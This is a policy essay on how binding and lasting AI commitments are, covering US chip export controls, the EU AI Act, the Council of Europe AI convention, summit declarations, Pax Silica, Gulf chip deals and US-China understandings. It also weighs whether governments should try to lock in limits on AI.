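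The same defence bill would ban Chinese vehicles in the United States until at least 2042. Companies including General Motors and Toyota lobbied for the vehicle ban, according to Shepardson and Freifeld. It would last more than ten times as long as the chip ban, probably in large part because it protects carmakers from competition, while the chip ban takes customers away from chipmakers.

### What would remain in the executive's hands

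Congress can write a chip threshold into law, but the executive still has to apply it. Under the April version of the AI OVERWATCH Act, Commerce could change the technical limits starting 24 months after it submitted a national AI strategy, if a majority of an interagency committee agreed and Congress had 30 days' notice. Commerce would also have to refuse licences for H200-class chips until 14 days after submitting that strategy. An administration could therefore allow sales to China sooner by submitting the strategy quickly, or block them for longer by delaying it.

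The certifications leave more room for judgement. Officials have to predict whether a Chinese buyer will help China's military and whether a sale will reduce the American lead. An administration that wants the sale will usually find a way to certify it as safe. The April bill would also put these duties in the part of the 2018 Act that section 1762 shields from most court challenges, so a critic could not sue on the ground that a certification was unreasonable.

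The ban on restricted chips would be harder to evade, because Commerce would have no discretion to license them, so any licence it granted would clearly exceed its powers. Anyone challenging such a licence would still need standing to sue, and standing is also the main difficulty with enforcing the 2023 statute on NATO withdrawal.

The April bill would also make some permissions permanent. American cloud companies that met security standards would no longer need certain licences to install chips in most other countries, provided they kept control of the chips. If smugglers or remote users exploited this exemption, a President who wanted tighter controls might have to ask Congress to change it.

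A President can even refuse to enforce a clear prohibition. In 2024 Congress required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to American app stores, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in January 2025. Trump then told the Justice Department not to enforce it and repeatedly extended that order, so TikTok kept operating for about a year before its owner completed a deal.

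A government can weaken a statute more easily by granting licences generously than by promising not to enforce it. A later government could still use the 2018 Act to prosecute chip companies that relied on such a promise, while companies with valid licences would have much less to fear.

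## What international AI commitments exist, and how firmly do they bind?

International AI commitments cover dozens of governments, but few are legally binding. The chip ban before Congress would be binding, but only on one government and for 18 months. The EU's AI Act is binding and in force, though the EU has already postponed part of it. The Council of Europe's AI convention will be binding once enough countries ratify it. Most of the AI agreements the United States has made since January 2025 are political commitments, which a new President could drop without notice. One of the most effective international arrangements, on chipmaking machines, works through national rules in the Netherlands and Japan.

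### A treaty with one ratification

In September 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries that is separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan and Israel, but not China. Only the EU has ratified it, on 15 May 2026.

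The convention takes effect only after five signatories, including three members of the Council of Europe, have ratified it and three more months have passed. The EU counts towards the five but not the three, because it is not a member. At least four more ratifications are therefore needed. If they all arrived on 15 December 2026, the convention would take effect on 1 April 2027.

Even then it would require little of most members. Under the Council of Europe (2024) text, governments promise to "adopt or maintain" measures that protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when public authorities use AI. A government that already has such laws could join without changing anything. For private companies, each government chooses between applying the convention's principles directly and taking "other appropriate measures". National defence is outside the convention, so a member could train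 any model it liked for its armed forces. Members also need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, and most research on unreleased systems is exempt.

Members must report on their progress to a conference of all members within two years of joining and periodically after that. No court can penalise a government that does too little. Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights* reports complaints about loopholes and this lack of enforcement. A member can leave with three months' notice.

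The Biden administration signed the convention on the first day. The Trump administration has not ratified it, but the signature still stands. If we count only formal exits, the commitment has survived a change of party, even though the United States has never had to carry it out. Trump could renounce the signature by letter, as the George W. Bush administration did in 2002 with the treaty that created the International Criminal Court.

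The EU's ratification means more because the EU has a law to back it. The European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). When it ratified the convention, the EU declared that it would apply it to private companies through its AI Act. The convention's requirements for companies in Europe therefore depend on a law that the EU can amend.

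### The EU AI Act: hard to leave, easier to postpone

The EU's AI Act is by far the hardest international AI commitment for a government to leave. It took effect in August 2024 and applies directly in all 27 member states. It bans some uses of AI, sets duties for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and regulates general-purpose models. A national government elected to scrap the Act could not do so alone. If a country refused to apply it, the European Commission could take that country to the EU's Court of Justice, which can impose fines. A country can get out on its own only by leaving the EU, which normally requires two years' notice and means giving up the other benefits of membership.

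But the member states can change the Act together. The Commission has to propose an amendment, and then a majority in the European Parliament and at least 15 governments representing 65 percent of the EU's population have to support it. The main duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them, and the Parliament and governments agreed on new dates in 2026. The duties now begin in December 2027 for most high-risk uses and in August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

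The Parliament passed the Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46. Elections that June moved the Parliament to the right, and the new one accepted the delay. Late technical standards, which companies needed in order to comply, and business complaints about cost probably contributed more to the delay than the election did. The rules on general-purpose models largely kept their original timetable.

The Act has so far kept any single government from reversing the policy, but it did not stop the EU from postponing the duties when enthusiasm fell more generally. The postponement took months, whereas BIS can change an export rule in days, so companies and campaigners had time to argue about the change beforehand.

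### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The best-known AI commitments come from a series of summits that Britain began at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration there recognising that the most advanced models could cause serious, even catastrophic harm. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, governments agreed to work towards common thresholds for severe risks, though China did not sign that statement. Sixteen companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they would set themselves.

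These are all political commitments without withdrawal clauses, and their first test under new governments went badly. At the Paris summit in February 2025, about 60 countries signed a declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The United States, three weeks into Trump's second term, refused to sign, as did Britain, where Labour had replaced the Conservative government that hosted the Bletchley summit. British officials said the text was too vague on global governance and national security. Neither government had to withdraw from the Bletchley Declaration to change course.

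The United States signed the declaration at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, along with China and more than 80 other countries. It focused on access to AI, skills and economic growth, and its initiatives were voluntary. Summit organizers kept American support partly by asking governments for less on safety.

The institutions that grew out of the summits have lasted better than the declarations. Britain and the United States both set up AI safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit, and both institutes still test advanced models. In 2025 the British one became the AI Security Institute and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. An international network of such bodies, founded in 2024, also dropped "safety" from its name. The new names reflect a shift in priorities, but staff who can test whether a model could help with a cyberattack are useful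 to governments with either set of priorities.

A smaller group tried to be more specific in November 2026. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments as signers: Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. Nine companies also signed, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to maintain ways to shut models down, including during training. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. The signers also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of safety evaluations in a standard format.

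Outsiders could check several of these promises, which is rare for an AI declaration. But Google, Meta and xAI are not on the list of companies, and neither the United States nor China signed. On incident reporting, the signers promised only to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help. France, the host, elects a new president in spring 2027, so it will soon have a government that did not make the declaration.

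### Pax Silica: many members and few duties

The Trump administration's main multilateral AI project is Pax Silica, which the State Department launched on 12 December 2025. It aims to reduce its members' dependence on China for the minerals, chips, energy and infrastructure behind AI. NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential* reproduces the founding declaration. The signers "encourage" partnerships, "seek" trusted networks and "intend" to strengthen cooperation. They recognise the importance of coordinating how they enforce their own technology controls, but do not promise to adopt any. The declaration has no withdrawal clause, and it contains almost no commitments that a member would need to withdraw from.

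The most valuable offer is a pledge to "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" across the full range of AI technology. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls this a reversal of the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have rationed chips to most countries, and notes that the United States had not attached any licensing requirements to the pledge. Members might stay in the group for fear of losing this access, but the United States has not guaranteed it.

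Membership in Pax Silica did not exempt Singapore, a trusted partner, from new US export controls. Singapore had been a member from the start, and it signed the group's second declaration in San Francisco on 15 November 2026. The next day, the US Bureau of Industry and Security filed a rule adding Singapore to the countries for which exporters need a licence to ship advanced chips. The rule responded to a reasonable concern about smuggling.

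The group has grown quickly, reaching 24 members when ten joined at a June 2026 summit. Open Magazine's *India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains Amid China Competition* lists the ten as Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, the EU, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands and Panama, although NE Global names the Netherlands among the countries that signed at the launch. At the same summit, 35 governments signed a separate statement on AI committing them to pro-growth policies over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration on regulatory policy* (2026). Governments can just as easily agree not to impose the limits that people who want lasting agreements on AI usually have in mind.

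Ten members, fewer than half the group, signed the San Francisco Declaration on the day: the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The State Department said the declaration gave the group "a common baseline and a path to act on it", according to The Hitavada's *India, 9 nations sign deal for super intelligence supply chains* (2026). The signers defined the "sensitive technologies" they want to protect as including goods, software, materials and know-how that could give a hostile actor a military advantage or undue economic leverage. They defined critical infrastructure to include ports, power systems and communications networks.

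The San Francisco signers proposed five working groups, on innovation policy, the use of advanced AI, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and the security of technology. These could matter if officials meet regularly, as they did in CoCom and still do at Wassenaar. But CoCom and Wassenaar also agreed on lists of goods to control. The San Francisco signers have no common control list and no binding joint limits on exports to China, according to the Chinese news site 观察者网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026). Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) adds that the declaration creates no tariffs, trade bans or treaty-like duties, and that any concrete measure depends on later decisions.

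Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign soon afterwards. Some EU members worried that Washington's broad definitions would limit their freedom to regulate technology. The Dutch position matters most because the Dutch company ASML makes the world's most advanced chipmaking machines.

### Where is the money for Pax Silica?

Shared spending could give governments a reason to stay in Pax Silica even without a legal duty to do so. In March 2026 the State Department announced plans to put $250 million of foreign aid into a Pax Silica fund, alongside private and sovereign-wealth money. *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), published by Bureaucracy Times, a small outlet that follows federal agencies, could not establish how much of the $250 million Congress had appropriated or the department had spent.

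The department also offered up to $50 million for a system to verify and speed up sensitive cargo, called the "Silicon Highway", starting in Panama. It accepted applications for eight days in August. The public grant listing showed the programme's estimated total funding as $0, which may be a clerical matter. As of 17 November, Bureaucracy Times had not identified a recipient.

In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean defends the project as the multinational effort best placed to keep the US lead in technology, a goal both American parties share. That shared goal is probably the best reason to expect something like Pax Silica to survive a change of President. But Bean also found few tangible results by the summer of 2026, and argued that signed investments, mineral contracts or money from Congress would make the initiative more durable. Any of these would give companies or legislators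 a reason to defend it.

Large projects can create opponents as well. In November, tens of thousands of people in the Philippines protested against a planned Pax Silica technology hub about the size of 3,000 football fields (Maxwell 2026, *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF*). The Philippines elects a new president in 2028, and a candidate could campaign against the hub. The American administration that created Pax Silica is still in office, so no change of government has yet tested US support for it.

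### Chip deals with the Gulf states

The United States also negotiates access to chips with individual countries. President Trump arrived in Saudi Arabia on 13 May 2025, the day the Commerce Department announced it was rescinding the Diffusion Rule. By the end of his Gulf tour, he had announced AI partnerships with Saudi Arabia and the UAE, including a planned data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually draw five gigawatts of power. Reuters reported a preliminary understanding that would let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. The Diffusion Rule's standard quota would have allowed the country about 50,000 over three years.

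In return, the Gulf governments promised to invest in the United States and to keep the chips away from China. The Biden administration disagreed with Trump's about how many chips the UAE could safely have, but it had also used access to American technology to pull the country away from Chinese suppliers. Its officials pressed G42, the UAE's leading AI company, to remove Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company in 2024.

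The partnerships are political commitments. They take effect through BIS licences, which came slowly. The Commerce Department did not authorise G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, to buy chips until November 2025, when it allowed each the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s. Under its regulations, BIS can revise, suspend or revoke any export licence without notice. A new President could therefore stop further shipments on the first day in office without breaking any treaty.

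The United States could not easily take back chips that have already arrived, though it could refuse to supply replacements or technical support. The UAE is spending money on buildings and power plants that are worth much less without American chips, while the United States can wait and see before approving the next batch. This gives the UAE a strong reason to keep its promises and a future American administration considerable leverage to change the terms.

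The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026) reports that the UAE and Qatar also signed the San Francisco Declaration. The declaration commits both countries to the general aim of protecting sensitive technology but gives them no right to receive chips.

### Dutch and Japanese controls on chipmaking machines

In January 2023, the Dutch and Japanese governments reached an understanding with the United States on chipmaking machines, but they never published it. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of equipment that July. In September, the Netherlands began requiring them for ASML's more advanced "immersion" machines, which use ultraviolet light to print circuits on silicon. Neither government named China in its rules. ASML already could not sell its most advanced machines to China, because the Dutch government had not licensed those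 sales since 2019.

A change of government has tested the Dutch controls better than it has most AI commitments. Mark Rutte's cabinet, which designed them, fell in July 2023, before they took effect. A new coalition took over a year later, with Geert Wilders's far-right Freedom Party as its largest member. The party had been in opposition when Rutte's government made the deal. Its foreign trade minister extended the controls to two older ASML machines in September 2024, and the government added measuring and inspection equipment in April 2025.

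These ministers had reasons to act besides conviction. In October 2023 the United States had claimed the right to license some of ASML's older machines because they contained American parts. The Dutch government took back control of these exports by licensing them itself. If a later government dropped the Dutch rule, American officials might make the decisions again. The new coalition also included a party from Rutte's coalition, so the break with the previous government was incomplete.

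Japan has kept its export controls under three prime ministers, Fumio Kishida, Shigeru Ishiba and Sanae Takaichi. All three belong to the Liberal Democratic Party, so this is weaker evidence that the controls would last across governments than if they had survived a change of ruling party.

In both countries, ministers made the rules under existing law and can repeal them without a vote in parliament, so the controls are legally no harder to reverse than a BIS rule. They have lasted because American pressure makes them harder to drop and because the officials in charge have generally agreed with their purpose. The United States is now concerned that the controls are too narrow, and the MATCH Act would press both governments to go further.

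### What the United States and China have agreed

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They did not sign an agreement. Each government published its own account of the meeting, neither account described how compliance would be checked, and Biden left office two months later. There is good reason to expect both sides to honour the commitment, since neither was known to want a computer to make that decision. For the same reason, it should not be treated as a model for limits that would require governments to give up something they want.

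When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a regular AI dialogue, open a channel for communicating about serious AI incidents, and call the technology "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reports that the governments also planned a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. At the same summit, they extended their trade truce by only two months.

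Both kinds of arrangement have lapsed before. The Biden administration held one round of AI talks with China, in Geneva in May 2024, and no second round followed. China suspended several military channels in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, although the telephone line still existed. A government can make an incident channel useless by not answering, and it is most tempted to do so in the kind of crisis the channel is meant for.

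Still, an incident channel has some advantages over a limit on AI development. It takes little to maintain, neither side gives up any capability, and a new government has no obvious reason to close it. If officials use it often for small matters, it may become as routine as Wassenaar's technical meetings.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November 2026. According to the US government, they agreed that humans must remain involved in major military decisions that use AI. That goes further than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. Its effect depends largely on what counts as a major decision, and on whether an officer who approves a target in a few seconds counts as involved.

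The two presidents also left such a promise out of their 19 November declaration with Vladimir Putin, reproduced in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). The three leaders promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and repeated that a nuclear war must never be fought, but they did not mention AI or human control of nuclear weapons.

### Britain's Manchester Compact

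Britain wants to bring the major powers into a broader agreement. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact" to keep humans in control of AI. It would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Burnham plans to pursue it in 2027, when Britain chairs the G20, a group of major economies.

The G20 includes both the United States and China, while the Paris Declaration did not have the support of both. But the G20 works by consensus, so either country could insist on weaker wording. It also normally produces political commitments, so if Britain succeeds, the compact would probably bind members no more firmly than the summit declarations do, unless they also wrote its terms into national law. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, so even Britain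 may sign the compact before passing a law of its own.

### What could a new government drop without notice?

A new American President could drop any of the US commitments below on the first day in office. The other governments that signed the summit declarations, the 2026 Paris Declaration or the Pax Silica texts could drop those commitments just as quickly. Dutch and Japanese ministers would have to issue new rules to drop theirs, but they owe their partners no formal notice. Only the EU's members are firmly bound, by the AI Act. If the Council of Europe convention enters into force, the EU itself would have to give notice to leave it.

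| Commitment | Legal force | Domestic implementation | Record under new governments | Can a new government drop it without notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding EU law | Applies directly in 27 countries | A new Parliament agreed to postpone major duties | No |
| Council of Europe convention | Binding once in force, with one of five ratifications so far | The EU uses its AI Act | Trump left Biden's signature in place but has not ratified | Yes, for countries that have only signed |
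| Dutch and Japanese chip-tool controls | Binding national rules behind an unpublished understanding | Licensing by each government | Kept in both countries and extended by a new Dutch coalition | Yes, by issuing a new rule |
| Gulf chip deals | Political commitments | BIS licences | Not yet tested | Yes, but not for chips already delivered |
| Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration | Political commitments | No common controls | Not yet tested in the United States | Yes |
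| Summit declarations, 2023 to 2026 | Political commitments | Testing institutes in some countries | New American and British governments refused the 2025 text, but kept their institutes | Yes |
| Paris Declaration of November 2026 | Political commitment | Left to each signer | Not yet tested | Yes |
| US-China statement on nuclear weapons, 2024 | Political commitment, unsigned | None announced | No known breach, but absent from the 2026 declaration with Russia | Yes |
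| US-China dialogue, incident channel and military AI understanding, 2026 | Political commitments | Few details published | Not yet tested | Yes |
| Manchester Compact | Proposal | None | Not applicable | Nothing to drop yet |

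## Does the lock-in argument hold for AI?

Governments can drop most current AI commitments without notice, so some people who want lasting limits would like firmer ones in place before the next election. They want lock-in, a condition in which later governments find a policy much harder to change than its makers found it to adopt. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Executive export controls change when governments change.
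2. International agreements raise the cost of reversing a policy.
3. The risks from AI will last longer than one government's term, so policy has to last longer too.
4. People who want limits on AI should therefore put their effort into agreements while willing governments are in office.

Writers defend different parts of the lock-in argument, and not always with elections in mind. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) calls recent American policy erratic and argues that controls need "alliances that bind them". It mainly warns that companies exploit gaps between national rules, but it adds that controls work only while Washington or Beijing wants to keep them.

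*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting dangerous advances in AI until development can continue safely. That could take several presidencies, so the agreement would achieve little if one election could end it.

In *Making American AI Export Promotion Work*, Leicht makes a similar case for acting quickly, but through markets instead of treaties. Leicht thinks the United States has only a couple of years to make other countries dependent on American chips and models before China can export a full alternative.

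### How well do the premises hold up?

Elections explain only some of the changes in executive controls. The Trump administration inherited the AI Diffusion Rule and the foundry rule in the same week but dropped only the Diffusion Rule, and it has since reversed several of its own policies. One reversal in 2026 involved AI models instead of chips. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) describes how BIS ordered Anthropic on 12 June to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it withdrew the models from everyone. By the start of July, the Commerce Department had reversed its ban on Fable 5.

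This slightly strengthens the lock-in argument. If an administration can reverse its own policy within weeks, a hard-to-break promise to other governments might keep policy stable between elections as well as after them.

Countries do lose something by leaving some agreements, as the lock-in argument assumes, but Schmidt's evidence of a diplomatic penalty does not cover political commitments, the form that most recent American AI agreements take. Members would lose a lot by leaving an agreement that gave them chips, but probably not by leaving a declaration of shared principles.

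AI policy plausibly needs to last longer than one presidential term. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, expects chips from Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. Denying chips to China could therefore still matter when the next American President takes office in January 2029. But this doesn't mean that any single rule needs to last that long, and officials have had to revise their chip thresholds repeatedly since 2022.

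The lock-in argument also depends on when the danger comes. Someone who expects the decisive developments in AI before 2029 should care more about what the present government does than about what its successor inherits. They have less reason to wait for a durable agreement, since a treaty may take years and BIS can act within days.

### Reversible in law, irreversible in effect

A President can restore a ban on chip sales almost at once but cannot recover chips that Chinese companies have already installed. McGuire estimated in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. If Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance shared them equally, each would get 750,000. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has the computing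 power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100s, which are slightly less capable than H200s.

Most of those sales have not happened, because Beijing did not want them. Tom's Hardware's *Trump says China is blocking Nvidia H200 purchases despite US approval* reports that Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy H200s, but no chips had shipped. The licensed chips were still not shipping in September, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that there had been "a paucity of orders", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

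Smuggling may have done more lasting damage than the change in licensing policy. Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee that recent news of smuggling and loopholes suggested "vast quantities" of the most advanced American AI technology had reached China. A shipment of chips gives its buyer a temporary advantage because chips become obsolete, but the models trained on them and what the buyer's engineers learn last longer.

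Tightening a control can also have effects that a later government cannot undo. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* concludes that the restrictions "clearly accelerated" China's long-standing effort to make its own chips. Oxford Economics' *US chip exports unlikely to derail China's local production push* (2026) dates the acceleration to 2019 and predicts that allowing H200 sales would not slow it. If that is right, lifting the ban would not reverse China's response to it.

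Sources disagree about how much that response has achieved. ITIF's *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership*, published in spring 2025, argued that Washington was hastening China's rise. It cited analysts who expected Huawei's Ascend 910C to match the H100's performance at 60 to 70 percent of the cost. Later evidence is less favourable to Huawei. McGuire reports that researchers at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, found the 910C performed 60 percent as well as an H100. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei's best 2026 chip has about half the arithmetic performance of the H100, which began shipping in 2022.

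| Estimate | Huawei AI chips produced in 2026 | Total computing power compared with Nvidia's in 2026 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire, central case | 1 million | Under 3 percent | 1 percent in 2027 |
| McGuire, high case | 2 million | About 4 percent | 2 percent in 2027 |
| Epoch AI | 1.5 million | Under 4 percent | About 1 percent in 2028 if Huawei uses only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory |

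High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, is Huawei's main bottleneck. Epoch AI estimates that only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026 use Chinese-made memory of this kind. Half of the 1.5 million use a slower type, and most of the rest depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. Epoch AI calculates that even if Chinese memory production grows 18-fold by the end of 2030, Huawei's output that year would be only 12 to 18 percent of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028.

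These estimates are strong evidence that Huawei is not about to catch up, but they don't show that the controls have no downside. China can be trying harder because of the controls and still be falling further behind. Epoch AI also describes how the controls could eventually help Huawei. Chinese AI companies that cannot get enough Nvidia chips have to use Huawei's, and their engineers find faults in its software that Huawei can then fix. This process has only begun, and the companies still prefer Nvidia hardware when they can get it.

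Graylin and Rosenwasser judge the controls by AI models instead of chips, and they think the controls have backfired. They cite traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models. They report that Chinese models that anyone can download went from under 2 percent of that traffic in late 2024 to about 61 percent of traffic among the top models in 2026. Chinese models have become popular there, but cheap, freely available models would probably have attracted developers without chip controls.

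They also treat foreign models released just after the June order against Anthropic as responses to it. The Chinese company Z.ai released one the next day and advertised its "borderless access". Z.ai must have built the model earlier, so the order could have affected only the timing or marketing of the release. But foreign customers may well remember that Washington cut off their access overnight, even though it soon reversed the decision.

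Nobody can observe how China's chip industry would have developed without the controls. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* warns against judging the controls from anecdotes and points to China's rise in solar panels and electric cars. China might have built a strong AI chip industry anyway, with help from the American companies selling to it.

People who favour lock-in can reply that irreversible effects make durability more important. If a single permissive government could release millions of chips, a treaty that delayed its exit by a year might prevent a good deal of harm. This is a persuasive reason to make controls harder to loosen, but it does not address the worry about Chinese self-reliance, because an allied agreement to deny China chips would give Beijing the same reason to build its own. An agreement that included China might reduce that incentive, but only if Beijing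 trusted Washington to keep supplying the chips.

### Agreements that provoke their own repeal

A leader who makes an agreement over strong domestic opposition gives opponents something to campaign against. In October 1994 the Clinton administration signed the Agreed Framework, in which North Korea promised to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two new reactors. Republicans won both houses of Congress less than three weeks later, and many of them regarded the deal as appeasement. The oil often arrived late, and work on the reactors fell years behind. In 2002 the George W. Bush administration accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, the oil deliveries stopped, and the deal collapsed. North Korean cheating was a large part of why it collapsed, but by then the agreement also had few defenders in Washington.

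By contrast, the ABM Treaty had support from both parties when the Senate approved it 88 to 2 in 1972, and it lasted 30 years. Broad support did not make it permanent. The comparison may also partly reflect a selection effect.

An AI agreement could be especially vulnerable to accusations of cheating. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* opposes signing one because outsiders could not tell a compliant research programme from one that broke the rules. The country that kept its promise would then be at a disadvantage. Chips and data centres might be easier to monitor than research, so this objection may be weaker against agreements that cover them. But if members could not check compliance, a new President who wanted to leave could accuse the other side of cheating, and the agreement's supporters would struggle to disprove the accusation.

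The best reply is that broad support may never come, and a policy can gain supporters after a narrow majority adopts it. No Republican in Congress voted for the final version of President Obama's health insurance law in 2010. Republicans campaigned for years on repealing it, but their last major attempt failed in the Senate in July 2017 by 51 votes to 49, after millions of people had gained coverage. An AI agreement that gave members cheaper chips or better security information might gain support in the same way. It would be harder to build support for an agreement that only limited development, because people can't tell whether it has spared them a disaster.

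The signing leader's party may also matter. President Trump himself reached the recent AI understandings with Xi Jinping, so Republicans may be less inclined to attack them than if a Democrat had reached them. Democrats could still abandon them, but they would have to decide that opposing Trump mattered more than the understandings.

### Control now or an agreement later

Pursuing an agreement can mean giving up control while it is being negotiated. Suppose officials could issue a chip rule today that would stay in force for an average of five of the next ten years. An equally strict agreement would take two years to negotiate and would then last for the remaining eight. With a 25 percent chance of success, the agreement would provide two years of control on average. That chance would have to exceed 62.5 percent for the agreement to provide more control than the rule.

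A government can usually issue an export rule first and negotiate an agreement afterwards, so it rarely has to choose between them as the calculation assumes. The rule may also help secure the agreement. The Carnegie Endowment described the AI Diffusion Rule as a compromise between controlling the technology, promoting American sales and gaining leverage over other governments.

Keeping an export control in place conflicts with using it as leverage when the other government wants it removed. Washington can use a chip ban to win a concession only if it is willing to relax the ban, and the more readily it does so, the less durable the ban is. Chips also lose their bargaining value once delivered, so a government that wants to keep its leverage has to supply them gradually.

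According to Morrison Foerster's *United States and China Reach Trade Agreement*, in autumn 2025 China agreed to suspend its October controls on rare earths for a year, while the United States suspended its rule on affiliates of blacklisted companies. The United States had therefore gained a concession from its rule within weeks. But each side mainly got relief from a restriction the other had just imposed, and neither accepted a limit on AI.

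Recent AI talks do not seem to have depended on chip concessions. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) reports that chip controls were absent from the leaders' May 2026 summit, partly because Beijing saw relief as less urgent. The two governments still agreed to resume their AI dialogue.

New controls did not stop Trump and Xi from reaching an understanding on military AI in November either. After BIS announced its rule on remote access to chips, China's foreign ministry said such practices "run counter to the common understandings reached by the two sides", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The two leaders reached their understanding two days later, and Bessent said it had "nothing to do with competition".

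Neither government has yet given up much in these talks. Beijing would presumably want more in return for limiting its most powerful AI systems, and it is unclear whether access to chips would be enough. McGuire thought China's refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a tactic to obtain better chips. China then held back from buying the more powerful H200 as well. It may be waiting for something even better, or it may prefer not to depend on American chips.

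If China simply wants independence, American controls have less bargaining value than their advocates assume. But Epoch AI's estimates suggest China will remain short of computing power for years, so its companies will still want American chips whatever Beijing prefers. Washington would have a reason to negotiate while that shortage lasts, but dropping the controls before getting anything in return would be unwise.

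### The danger of fixing the wrong rule

Even a successful lock-in could do harm if the rule were mistaken. David Collingridge described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, society can still change it easily, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say what should change. Once the effects are clear, people have built their lives and businesses around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. For example, refiners began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s. Fuel stations and engines came to depend on it, and countries took many decades to remove it.

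Collingridge's dilemma applies to AI rules as well as to AI. A government that acts early has to guess which limits will matter. The Diffusion Rule's control on model weights depended on how much computing went into training, but Chatham House points out that developers now get better results through more efficient algorithms and model designs. If that continues, a dangerous model might fall below a threshold that looked sensible when officials set it, and by then companies and regulators will have organised their work around that threshold.

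Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, concludes that there are "too many uncertainties to adopt rigid rules". Graylin and Rosenwasser, who favour more AI regulation in the United States, also accept that heavy-handed rules can hold back a fast-moving field and protect established companies. An agreement among many governments would probably be harder to correct than a national rule, because every member might have to agree to the change.

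Delay can entrench mistakes as well. If governments wait for better evidence, companies will build data centres, customers will come to depend on AI systems, and the industry will have more money to oppose limits. Collingridge advised decision-makers to prefer options they could easily correct, rather than to wait.

That advice is hard to apply when one possible mistake is irreversible. Scher and colleagues want governments to halt dangerous development because they fear that superintelligence could cause human extinction. Governments could later lift an unnecessary halt, though medical and economic progress would have been lost. The case for a strict early rule therefore depends largely on how likely extinction is.

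*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, considers a more cautious course in which governments would preserve their ability to stop AI research without stopping it yet. The draft advises against this on the grounds that the situation is already out of hand. People who are less certain of that may prefer the cautious course, since it would give governments time to learn which limits are needed.

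### Could AI make bad institutions permanent?

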